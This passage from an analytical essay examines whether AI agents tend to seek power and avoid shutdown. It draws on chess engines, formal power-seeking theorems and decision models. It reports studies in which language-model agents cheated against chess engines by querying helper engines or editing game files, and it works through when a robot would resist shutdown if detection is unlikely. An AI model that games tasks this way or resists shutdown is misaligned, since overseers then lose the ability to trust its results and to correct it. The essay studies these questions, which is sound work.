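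Resources don't always help, even in chess. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that can't accomplish anything. Black can move the king back and forth indefinitely, so the position is a draw. Stockfish evaluates it as clearly winning for White, and the evaluation changes only when someone plays out the moves. The engine's preference for material is a rule of thumb that works in most positions but fails in this one. A much stronger player can also win with less material. The post mentions that the engine Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura in 2020 while two pawns down.

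In the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals*, one commenter argues that a superintelligent AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is within the legal moves of chess. The writer replies that every AI is trained in a more or less narrow domain, since no training environment is as complex as the world, and asks for a better example of a goal-oriented AI in a complex environment. Language models playing chess are a useful comparison because they can have the same goal as an engine but many more ways to pursue it.

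### Language models told to win

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI, reported that when it told language models to beat a strong chess engine, some of them tampered with the game instead of playing it. *Specification gaming*, also called *reward hacking*, means getting a high score in training or testing by a route that the designers did not intend.

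*Winning at All Cost* (2025) found that models had similar ideas in tic-tac-toe, although they could only propose code, not run it. Some suggested replacing the opponent's program with one that passed its turn. When told not to lose, models often declined to play, which satisfies the instruction. Being switched off would satisfy it equally well, so a machine with this goal would have no reason to protect itself.

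Later researchers have repeated the chess experiment with newer models. In a 2026 test by Dean Valentine of Goodhart Labs, an agent plays Stockfish, without being told its opponent's name, on a computer where it can also reach a chess engine. Asking that engine to search for a move during the game counts as cheating. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reran the test in *CheatBench* with one sentence of the instructions changed. They replaced a statement that the researchers wanted to measure the agent's ability to beat the best chess algorithms with one that mentioned only its "chess ability with other players".

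| Agent | Cheated under the original wording | Cheated under the new wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 20 games | 3 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Twenty games is a small sample. A model that cheats in 10% of games would still play 20 games without cheating about one time in eight. But the drop for Astra is much too large to be due to chance.

Phan and colleagues point out that no agent can beat the best engines by its own play, so the original wording sets an impossible task and leaves the agent unsure what the user wants. Someone might reasonably take it as permission to use an engine. But the effect of changing the wording doesn't show whether the agent was unsure what the user wanted or cared only about winning, because an agent that cared only about winning would also change its behaviour in this way. It has little to lose by cheating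 when it thinks honest play is hopeless, and less to gain from cheating when it thinks it can win fairly.

The benchmark's own board games are better for this purpose because each agent starts from a winning position. They include thirty hard chess puzzles and twenty Go positions. The agent plays against an engine, which the instructions describe as another AI model, in a tournament meant to evaluate its playing ability. The agent can make moves, read files and restart the game up to six times. If it looks around, as the chess and Go instructions tell it to, it can find the address of a service that recommends moves. Researchers count it as cheating if the agent requests a move from that service, tries to get help from another engine or edits the game's files, even if the attempt fails.

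| Agent | Cheated in board games |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 34% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% |

The instructions don't expressly forbid outside help, so some of these agents may have misunderstood the rules. To check, the researchers added "Don't cheat!" to the chess instructions and kept the position and opponent the same. GPT-6 Astra then never cheated, while Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87% of games. Astra's behaviour evidently depended on what it understood to be allowed, which would make no difference to a machine that valued only winning. Gemini's behaviour is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

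The results also depend on the software that connects a model to its tools. Claude Opus 5 never cheated in the board games when it ran in its maker's software, but cheated in 26% of them in a general-purpose alternative. For Kimi K3, the same switch lowered the rate from 31% to 14%. A low cheating rate in one task is also weak evidence of a low rate in others. DeepSeek V4 Pro left the engine alone in every board game but cheated in every episode of several other tasks, including a writing test and a drawing competition.

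These agents come closer to Omohundro's robot than any chess engine does, because they used another program to help them win. But they only borrowed a few moves, which is a very small form of resource acquisition, and nobody threatened to switch them off. The experiments support the view that having more options can lead to behaviour that the goal of winning never produced in an engine. We can't tell from them whether an agent would keep gathering computing power after the game.

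It is also unclear whether the agents worked out that cheating would help or had learned a habit of looking for shortcuts. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models, each with an earlier version and one given further reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The later version gamed its instructions more in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on others, perhaps because much of the training involved code. The increases could reflect a learned habit, but they could also reflect better planning, since some earlier versions couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat at it.

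Letting a model reason for longer might help decide between the two explanations. If cheating is a reflex, the model could use the extra time to reconsider, but if it is deliberate, the model might cheat more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that every model they tested cheated more with high reasoning effort than with low, but the difference was often small, and two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning. Both explanations may be partly right.

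### What natural selection explains

Animals protect themselves and look for food although nobody programmed them to, so they can seem like natural evidence for the drives. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos that four billion years of evolution show that whatever wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. Grass has survived for tens of millions of years without planning to deceive anyone, and the article suggests that Harari's view of evolution may be skewed.

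In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, an essay for the website Human Progress, Maarten Boudry argues that animals are a misleading guide to machines. Genes that helped their carriers to survive and reproduce became more common, so evolution produced creatures that try to stay alive. Chess programs have not gone through a similar process, and their "goal" lasts for one game or even one move. No engine resists being switched off, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. Boudry thinks people expect machines to fear death because, until recently, every agent they knew was a product of natural selection.

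The exceptions he mentions support his account. A honeybee dies after stinging a mammal, and a female praying mantis may eat the male after mating. A worker bee rarely has offspring, so if her death protects the hive, her genes may do better than if she had saved herself. Selection favours an animal's survival only as far as it helps spread its genes. The chess robot values its life in much the same way, as a means to winning, and would give it up to be replaced by a better player. Unlike the bee, the robot has to work out that the sacrifice is worthwhile.

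Boudry's argument therefore removes a piece of evidence for the thesis but doesn't refute the thesis. If selection alone can explain why a deer runs from a wolf, the deer doesn't show that planning leads to self-protection. But Omohundro's argument never relied on evolution, and a behaviour can have more than one cause. People pay into pensions and back up their files because they can foresee needing the money or the files, and evolution can't have given them a specific instinct for either.

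He also discusses a view he attributes to Dan Hendrycks, that competition between companies is already subjecting AI to natural selection. Boudry and his co-author Simon Friedrich think it looks more like domestication, since people choose to keep the systems that are cooperative and obedient. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't support his conclusion. Sheep let farmers handle them and still run from wolves. Domestication has made them easier to control without removing their wish to stay alive, so it illustrates how something can counteract a drive in particular situations.

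Boudry concedes that if people let superintelligent systems compete, vary and copy themselves without supervision, he would expect the survivors to resist being switched off. He worries about AI "going feral" in this way, as domestic animals sometimes do, and thinks self-replicating systems should probably be banned.

Otherwise he advises designers to give AI conditional goals, such as doing a task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. The exact wording of the goal matters. Suppose a chess robot wins five games an hour. If its goal is to win as many games as possible while running, it will win 500 in 100 hours but only 50 if someone stops it after ten, so it still has a reason to stay on. If its goal is a high average of wins per hour, the expected average is five either way and it has no such reason, although after a lucky start it would do better to stop before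 its average fell.

He also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown reduces the system's reward to zero, but such a rule may be much harder to build into a machine's values than to state. In the earlier example, the chess robot expected 4,500 wins if it accepted a 10% chance of shutdown and 4,900 if it prevented it. If resistance always brings the score to zero, the robot accepts the risk. But if the score falls to zero only when someone notices, and that happens 5% of the time, resisting is worth 0.95 × 4,900 = 4,655, so the robot resists. It would accept the risk only if the chance of detection were above about 8%.

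### People who accept limits

People combine planning with wide knowledge of the world, so they are a better test of the thesis than bees or chess engines. Boudry quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's joke that we know of an advanced intelligence that doesn't turn into a ruthless conquistador, namely women. Boudry adds in a footnote that women still have a strong instinct for self-preservation and don't let others tamper with their goals. So the joke responds to the claim that intelligence leads to conquest, but not to the claim that it leads to these milder drives.

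The critic and the defender in *Why would an AI try to figure out its goals?* disagree about why people don't murder their neighbours. The defender credits fear of punishment, and adds that people do kill in war, when society approves. The critic is confident that most people wouldn't kill a neighbour even if they could get away with it, because the law works only when most people are basically honest. Neither offers data, but both describe familiar behaviour. People do things for a cause or a country that they would never do for personal gain, and many return a lost wallet when nobody is looking.

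People's restraint is only limited evidence, because most people have never had a chance to take very much without others of similar strength resisting. An agent without rivals wouldn't face that resistance, and a few rulers who came close to that position behaved far worse than the average person. Still, people don't generally use every safe opportunity to gain money or influence, so foresight alone doesn't make an agent greedy.

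The defender replies that a limit works like a penalty in a utility function. Suppose a night guard at a bank could take cash without any risk of being caught. Each £1,000 is worth one point to her, and stealing subtracts 500 points because she would hate to be a thief. She won't take £20,000, since 20 − 500 is negative. The function describes her honesty well, and she is still a maximiser.

But it also predicts that she would steal £600,000. A guard with an absolute rule against stealing would refuse any sum, and someone who had only seen both guards turn down £20,000 couldn't tell them apart. If the first guard refuses £600,000 too, the defender can raise the penalty to 1,000 points, and raise it again after the next refusal, so no observation could count against the theory. To make it testable, the defender would have to estimate the penalty from some of the guard's choices and use it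 to predict others.

Even a successful prediction would depend on knowing how much the guard dislikes stealing, whereas the thesis is meant to work without knowing what an agent values. The critic argues that goals in decision theory, like particles in Newtonian physics, are a useful approximation, and that when they lead to an absurd result, someone has misapplied the theory.

The defender accepts that agents with complex values have more scope to override the drives, but thinks that the drives still influence their behaviour. That seems a fair description of people. The guard locks her own front door and would like a pay rise, but whether she would rob the bank depends on her conscience.

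## Theorems that count which goals favour staying switched on

We can't predict whether the guard will rob the bank without knowing how much she dislikes stealing, but supporters of the AI drives thesis want it to hold for agents whose values nobody knows. One way to make predictions about such agents is to consider every goal they might have and count how many favour staying switched on. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach and proves that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most goals of a certain kind favour avoiding shutdown.

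### A robot in a Markov decision process

The theorem is about agents in a *Markov decision process*, a simple mathematical model of repeated choice. The model has four parts:

- a set of states, which are the ways the agent's world can be;
- a set of actions;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, based only on the present state and the action;
- a reward function, which gives each state a number that the agent collects whenever it is in that state.

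Suppose a robot stands in a hall with four doors. Three lead to a kitchen, a library and a garden, and the fourth leads to a state in which the robot is off. Each door locks behind the robot, so it stays wherever it goes. It then collects that state's reward at every step, even when it is off, because the model has to allow for goals that being off would serve.

A *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how patient the agent is. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its full value. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 one step from now and 0.81 two steps from now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one that earns the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

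If the kitchen is worth 0.2, the library 0.9, the garden 0.4 and being off 0.6, the robot's optimal policy is to go to the library. If being off were worth 1, the robot would shut itself down.

### How much power a state gives

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over the reward functions it might have:

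Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the discounted total reward that an optimal policy earns starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front converts a total over endless steps into an average per step. Without it, the figure would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

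Suppose we draw each state's reward at random, evenly between 0 and 1. If being off has a reward of r, the total is r/(1 − γ). Subtracting r leaves rγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. Since r averages 0.5, the off state has a power of 0.5. From the hall, the robot can go to whichever of the four states is best, and the highest of four such rewards averages 0.8, so the hall has a power of 0.8. A hall with 99 doors would have a power of 0.99.

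Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents sometimes don't seek power in this sense, so being optimal doesn't by definition mean seeking power. In a version of their example, a robot starts at a crossroads. One road leads north to a village where the robot can settle, or from which it can go on to a junction with roads to two more villages. A second road leads from the crossroads straight to the junction. The northern village has a power of 3/4, because the robot can still choose among three places to settle, while the junction has a power of only 2/3. But a patient robot should go north only if the northern village is the best of the three, which is true for a third of reward functions. For the rest, going north would be a detour.

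### What "most" means

To make claims about most reward functions, Turner and colleagues count the ways to assign a set of rewards to the states. In the hall example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the three rooms and the off state. The off state gets the highest reward in six of these, so shutting down is best for one reward function in four. With 99 rooms instead of three, it would be best for one in a hundred.

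In these theorems, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every starting assignment of rewards, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards support the claim as oppose it. This definition doesn't require assuming any particular probabilities for the rewards. It is a weak sense of "most" because it allows a tie, though in the hall example the majority is three to one.

The first of their two main results is that having more options tends to mean having more power. If everything the robot could do from one state has a counterpart in what it could do from another, the robot has at least as much power in the second state for most reward functions. When the robot must choose between actions leading to two such sets of options, choosing the one that leads to the larger set also tends to be optimal, provided it can't reach either set another way.

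The second result is about agents that care about their average reward in the long run. For most reward functions, such an agent will not end up staying for ever in any given state, such as being off, if there are others it could stay in. The proof pairs each reward function that makes being off the best option in the hall with one that swaps the rewards for being off and being in the library, which makes the library best. No two of these reward functions share the same partner, so the ones that favour shutdown can't be in the majority.

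The robot is just as unlikely to settle in the library, which is also best for one reward function in four, so this result isn't specific to shutdown. But in most buildings a robot can visit the library and leave again. It can't leave the off state, so to avoid staying off, it has to avoid being switched off at all.

The share of reward functions that favour shutting down also depends on γ, the weight the robot gives to future rewards. Suppose the hall has only two doors, one to the off state and one to a corridor that leads to the three rooms. If γ is 0, the robot considers only the next state, and the corridor and the off state are equally likely to have the higher reward. It therefore shuts down for half of the reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the reward for passing through the corridor stops mattering, and the share falls to a quarter.

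Turner and colleagues apply the second result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" screen, while going right keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions for the game's states therefore favour going right, even though most of them have nothing to do with the usual score.

Turner and colleagues also say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power. The theorems assume a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and an exactly optimal policy. Designers don't choose reward functions at random either, although Turner and colleagues think it may be hard to pick one that avoids bad kinds of power-seeking.

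### Agents that aren't optimal

Real agents are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where there is always a policy that picks the winning ticket, but it would be strange to say that you have the power to win. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore replace optimality with a weaker condition. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In their Pac-Man example, the settings are the utilities of three outcomes:

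| Change to the settings | Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Pac-Man ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 0 | The ghost |
| Swap ghost and cherry | 5 | 10 | 0 | The cherry |
| Swap ghost and apple | 0 | 5 | 10 | The apple |

Each setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost can be changed into two others that send him to a fruit. Turner and Tadepalli prove that if every ghost setting can be changed in n such ways, and all the resulting settings are different, then at least n times as many settings steer him away from the ghost as send him to it. In the robot's hall, this gives the full three-to-one majority.

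The new condition covers many agents that don't maximise anything. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples picks its outcome at random, so it escapes the ghost two times in three. Calling this agent power-seeking would be misleading, because it has no interest in staying alive. An agent that always goes to the ghost, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable, and use the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. An older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so no change to its rewards can send it elsewhere. A better explorer might stay in that room because it gets more reward for keys than for swords. If we swap the two rewards, it leaves to look for a sword. They suggest that the agents of 2022 were safe to train because they couldn't learn anything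 as complicated as resisting shutdown, even if their rewards would have favoured it.

### From avoiding shutdown to taking control

Thorstad raises three objections to using Turner's theorem in arguments about catastrophe. He points out that those arguments rely on catastrophic goal pursuit, the claim that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, whereas the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

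Thorstad adds that their definition of power doesn't bridge this gap. An agent gains power in their sense whenever it becomes better placed to achieve its goals, which might be to save the whales or to benefit humanity. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that disempowering people could close off some options, so even an agent that likes to keep its options open may have reason to leave people in charge of their own lives.

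Another result in the 2021 paper strengthens this objection. If the robot can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states can differ by at most 1 − γ. Suppose the robot can always pick up a key or put it down in one step. If γ is 0.99, holding the key adds at most 0.01 to its power, because without the key it is only one step away from having it. The theorems are therefore most informative about choices the robot can't reverse, like shutdown. Resources like the key would matter more if a rival might take them first.

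A defender of the AI drives thesis can answer that self-preservation is itself one of the drives, so a theorem about shutdown is relevant even if it doesn't imply conquest. This is a good answer, because the thesis doesn't claim that machines will disempower anyone. But it doesn't help someone who wants to use the theorem to predict a catastrophe.

Another theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, deals with resources directly. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, explains that their agent divides its resources among separate regions of its world. What it does in a region at one step affects the resources it has at the next. Suppose a robot cares only about region A, and spending 10 units of energy in region B would yield 15. The robot will do so and use the extra 5 in region A, even if this ruins region B for whoever lives there. If its goal also gave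 enough weight to the inhabitants of B, it would leave them alone.

This comes closer to what the catastrophe argument needs, but the model has to specify how regions produce resources and what the agent cares about. Tarsney makes a similar criticism of all these theorems. They assume an agent adds up discounted rewards over time, or has been trained to, and they make substantial assumptions about the situations it faces. He therefore thinks they give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations.

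### Dreamland

Thorstad next objects that if the count were a good guide to behaviour, we could easily make agents harmless. He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Nothing that happens there affects the outside world. In one state the agent might count sheep, and in another it might do some other harmless task in its head.

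Suppose the robot's hall has the same three rooms as before, but the fourth door now leads to a Dreamland with 300 states. If we draw all 303 rewards in the same way, the best state is in Dreamland 300 times out of 303, or about 99% of the time. By the same reasoning that made the robot avoid shutdown, it should walk into Dreamland and stay there.

Defenders could accept this conclusion, but they would then have to accept that designers can solve the problem by telling their agents about Dreamland. They could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that the 300 states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If 300 harmless states can count as one, the number of states on each side of a door is no longer much help in predicting which door an agent will choose.

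The best answer, I think, is to count outcomes that an agent might care about separately.

For a robot that wants coffee, all 300 dream states are equally bad, and adding another 300 would change nothing. If we count Dreamland as a single outcome, it is best for one reward function in four, just as shutdown was. But the defender then has to explain why the kitchen, the library and the garden should count as three outcomes when 300 dream states count as one. Counting them this way is reasonable if the robot's goal concerns the outside world, but the theorem was supposed to apply without any knowledge of what the goal concerns.

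A defender can also question whether Dreamland would make a real machine safe. In the model, nothing can interrupt the dreams, but a real machine counting sheep would run on electricity, and someone could unplug it. If it wanted to keep counting and knew about the plug, it would have the same reason to protect itself as a robot that wanted to keep playing chess.

### Rearranged goals and trained agents

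Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its actual goal, not on rearrangements of it. If a robot values being off most, it will shut itself down, even though three quarters of the rearrangements favour a room. The other rearrangements matter only if the robot could easily have ended up with one of them.

Thorstad gives the example of meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to rearrange these values among the four acts, and helping has the highest value in only six, the same share as for shutdown in the hall. But his upbringing didn't assign his values at random, so this doesn't mean he had a three in four chance of becoming someone who would rather commit a crime. He argues that training doesn't assign an AI's values at random either.

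Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, offer defenders a possible answer by counting only the goals that training leaves open. They call a goal training-compatible if everything the agent did in training was optimal for it. Suppose a robot learns to work in one building and then moves to another, from which it can't return to any state it met in training. Its training placed no limits on the rewards for states in the new building, so we can rearrange them freely and every resulting goal is still training-compatible. If the new building has n states that a sufficiently patient robot can keep returning to, at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals favour avoiding shutdown.

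The proof also requires that no reward is negative. In this version, the robot collects the reward for shutdown only once but can collect a room's reward repeatedly. If every room had a reward of −1, shutting down would let the robot avoid further losses.

This way of modelling shutdown has a large effect on how often shutdown is best. Suppose γ is 0.9, the robot can settle in any of three rooms at the next step, and we draw the rewards evenly between 0 and 1. A room's reward counts ten times, so shutdown is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of every room. This happens in one of every 4,000 draws. In Turner's version, where the robot keeps collecting a reward while it is off, shutdown is best in one of every four.

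Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and hope that later work will relax them. The hardest to defend is that training picks at random among the compatible goals, and their own example suggests that it doesn't. In the game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The goal it had learned was wrong but closely related to the intended one.

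Turner put the same problem to Krakovna, using the example of a network that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Some reward functions compatible with its training would send it to the bottom left of a new maze, and most have nothing to do with cheese or the top right. But the network tended to go to the top right and look for cheese there. Krakovna replied that seeking power would probably still be useful for the goals that such networks learn. She has a point, since an agent can't reach the coin, the cheese or the end of the level while it is switched off. But her reply considers the likely goals one by one, as Omohundro did, and no longer depends on counting rearrangements.

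### Turner's later view

Turner now warns against using the theorems to predict what trained systems will do. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) calls his two papers irrelevant counting arguments and regrets the thousands of hours he spent on them. He thinks he misunderstood the role of reward. In most modern training, a reward determines how strongly the system's parameters change after it acts. The trained system doesn't have to want the reward or anything else that a reward function describes.

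He also repeats another essay's example of how counting can fail. Researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 problems. Such networks do learn to add, because training favours some functions over others. But if we only counted the functions that fit those 992 problems, we would expect the network to fail on almost every new one. Each problem has 19,999 possible answers, so only one in 19,999 of those functions gets a particular new problem right. Similarly, most possible goals could favour avoiding shutdown, but training might still be unlikely to produce one of those goals.

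A commenter on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* replies that developers design reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward. The commenter argues that if an agent would be dangerous even when training worked perfectly, imperfect training is unlikely to make it safe while leaving it capable. This is a fair reason to study optimal agents, but it doesn't show that the developers' chosen reward function is one that favours avoiding shutdown. They would still have to examine that function.

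Turner's criticism doesn't extend to systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about training powerful AI for a very long time to pursue outcomes in varied environments, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce agency. He has also said that the 2022 theorem is informative about the default incentives of decision-makers that care about outcomes, such as how many diamonds they end up with. On this view, researchers need evidence that a system cares about outcomes before the theorem can help them predict its behaviour.

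### Which maximisers the theorems describe

Turner's 2021 theorem assumes much more than an as-if maximiser. Its agent gets rewards for states and adds them up over time, so the theorem doesn't cover the utility function that rewards only one exact series of twitches, unless each state includes a record of everything that came before. The agent also has to find the best policy. Agents in the 2022 theorem needn't be maximisers at all, but their choice of outcome must still meet the retargetability condition.

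Neither theorem requires a single-goal planner that models the whole world. An optimal Pac-Man player is a task-bound maximiser, and the 2021 theorem applies to it because the game contains ghosts and a "game over" screen. To get a prediction about a real off switch, we have to include the switch in the model and assume the agent takes it into account.

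## Models of an agent whose desires are unknown

Turner's 2021 theorem is about an agent that collects rewards as it moves between states. Philosophers have since tested the AI drives thesis on a more general agent that maximises expected utility and has random desires. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), concludes from one such model that the thesis of instrumental convergence is mostly false. Tarsney concludes from another that the claim about power "contains at least an element of truth". The two models' results agree more than these conclusions suggest.

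### Drawing desires at random

Gallow imagines a superintelligent, rational agent called Sia, whose desires are unknown. She might want to calculate digits of pi or to put the Nike logo on the Moon. Gallow thinks it reasonable to doubt that an intelligent machine must have desires, and that training would leave them so unpredictable. He sets both doubts aside to find out what rationality alone would lead Sia to do.

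His model lists the *worlds*, or ways that things might turn out, and gives each one a score for how much Sia would like it. He draws the scores at random under three conditions:

- no world has a higher average score than any other;
- a score is as likely to be above the average by a given amount as below it by the same amount;
- knowing the score of one world tells us nothing about the score of another.

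In what Gallow calls a *grand-world* decision, a world includes what Sia does as well as what results, so she can care about the action itself. For example, she might dislike breaking off her calculation of pi to use people's atoms for something else. In a *small-world* decision, two different choices can lead to exactly the same world, so Sia can't care which of them she made.

### A single choice

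When Sia has only two options and expects different things from them, she is equally likely to prefer either. This holds even if one option is to seize a factory and the other is to leave it alone. If we start with any desires that favour seizing the factory and move every score to the opposite side of the average, keeping its distance from the average the same, we get equally likely desires that favour leaving the factory alone.

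With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Gallow gives an example in which her chances of choosing three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. We get the same figures if the scores follow a bell curve and the options differ like this:

| What the option leads to | Chance that Sia chooses it |
|---|---|
| One world for certain | 38% |
| Two worlds, equally likely | 33% |
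| Four worlds, equally likely | 29% |

An option that leads to one world is worth that world's score, which may be very high or very low. An option that might lead to any of four worlds is worth their average score, which is usually middling. A middling option beats a single rival about half the time, but it seldom beats all of several rivals, because at least one of them is likely to score very high.

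Gallow also proves that, in a grand-world decision with n options, Sia has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. With three options the minimum is 25%, so we can't rule any of them out. With 20 options it is about 1 in 500,000, so the result rules out very little.

He sees no general connection between leaving less to chance and the drives. If Sia makes herself more intelligent, she might leave more to chance, since she can't predict what her more intelligent self will choose. If she is a new and disruptive kind of agent, the future may also be less predictable with her in it than without her.

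### Choices that lead to other choices

Omohundro's argument is about putting yourself in a better position for later, so a single choice isn't a good test of it. Gallow therefore also considers decisions with several stages. In one, Sia can either keep her present desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make her choose a. If all the scores come from the same distribution, three outcomes are equally likely to be her favourite: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, and changing them and getting a. Two of the three require her to keep her desires, so the probability that she keeps them is two-thirds.

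This confirms one of Bostrom's predictions, but the result doesn't depend on anything special about desires. Sia tends to keep hers because changing them would take b away. If a bargain gave her access to more prizes in exchange for new desires, the same calculation would favour the change. The result also doesn't conflict with *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, which denies that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Gallow claims only that Sia will more often satisfy the desires she has when she decides if she keeps them.

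His clearest example of a bias towards having more choices is a game in which Sia sees a new prize each day and either takes it, which ends the game, or waits. Suppose there are ten prizes and she has to take the tenth if she gets that far. Taking the first prize is best only if she likes it more than all nine others, which has a probability of one in ten. She therefore waits on the first day 90% of the time, even though the first prize is as likely as any other to be her favourite.

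The same difference between whole plans and first moves came up in a discussion of Gallow's 2023 draft. A commenter argued that most random agents would improve their technology early because it would give them more control later. Gallow replied that two biases work in opposite directions. More plans may begin with the better technology, but those plans may also be less predictable, and he didn't know which bias was stronger. He was confident only that, for any two complete plans, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The commenter answered that instrumental convergence is about first moves, and that nearly all the best plans could still begin by improving technology. The commenter thought this could happen even in a world without chance, where the technology makes each later action more powerful but adds no actions, so neither bias applies.

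A hypothetical robot has 100 seconds to move along a ten-metre track. Each second, it can roll forward one centimetre or stand still. If it spends the first second fitting a faster motor, it can roll forward ten centimetres or stand still in each remaining second. Without the motor it can stop at 101 places, all within the first metre, while with the motor it can stop at 100 places spread along almost the whole track.

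If we draw a separate score for each place, as Gallow does, the motor gives the robot no advantage. If the robot instead wants to get as close as possible to a randomly chosen spot, the motor helps for about nine spots in ten. Goals like making paperclips or delivering coffee resemble the second kind, because an outcome close to what the agent wants is usually better than one nothing like it. Gallow's third condition rules out this pattern, so his model may understate how useful technology would be to agents with recognisable goals.

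### Why more choices need not mean survival or conquest

Gallow denies that Sia's tendency to favour acts that give her more choices later amounts to a drive for self-preservation. He imagines offering her Russian roulette. She can stop, which ends the game with her alive, or play and face a one in six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so she is more likely to play at least once. If there are at most two rounds, the scores follow a bell curve, and she chooses her plan at the outset and keeps to it, she plays the first round about 64% of the time.

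Few people would choose like this, because most of us prefer almost any world in which we are alive to one in which we are dead. Sia has no such preference. A world without her is as likely to please her as any other, and its score is unrelated to the scores of other worlds without her. The example shows that an agent can favour a risky move because it *might* lead to more choices. We learn less from it about an agent with a project to finish, because that agent would lose the project in every outcome where it dies.

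The number of plans matters in this way if Sia is *resolute*, meaning she picks the best complete plan and then follows it. Gallow also considers a *sophisticated* Sia, who predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and takes that into account. The sophisticated Sia is also biased towards having more choices, but she is more likely than the resolute Sia to refuse the roulette.

Gallow next asks whether any of the biases would lead Sia to eliminate people. People might interfere with her, so she might have more choices without them. But other agents also present her with decisions, and a world without them might contain very few. A plan to kill everyone could leave much to chance, because its outcome would depend on how people fought back. Even if people threatened some of her desires, they might help her satisfy others.

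He also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". If you ask him to pick a whole number up to a billion, he is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but he probably won't pick either. Similarly, Sia could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, and still be very unlikely to do either.

Some people have told Gallow that a superintelligence would seek resources because getting them would cost it so little. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that Sia's costs are low without knowing her desires. He is right about costs such as boredom or guilt. But a defender of the argument can mean that Sia would need less time and fewer materials than we would, and could use what she saved for something else.

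### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney represents an agent's situation as a decision tree. At some points the agent picks a branch, and at others chance determines the branch, with known probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. A *strategy* specifies what the agent would do at each choice, and so determines a lottery over the outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, so it picks the branch that lets it reach the best lottery.

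He assumes that exchanging utilities between outcomes never makes a utility function more or less likely, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all the outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the utilities of different outcomes to be unrelated. If two branches are equally good, the agent tosses a coin.

In the simplest case, a robot chooses between a machine that offers coffee or tea and one that offers only coffee. Suppose no robot likes the two drinks equally. Half of the possible robots prefer tea, so they all go to the machine that offers both. The other half prefer coffee, which they can get from either machine, so they toss a coin to choose one.

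Chance of choosing the machine with both = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

A random robot therefore takes the larger set 75% of the time. If the choice were between ten drinks and one of those ten, it would take the larger set 95% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95).

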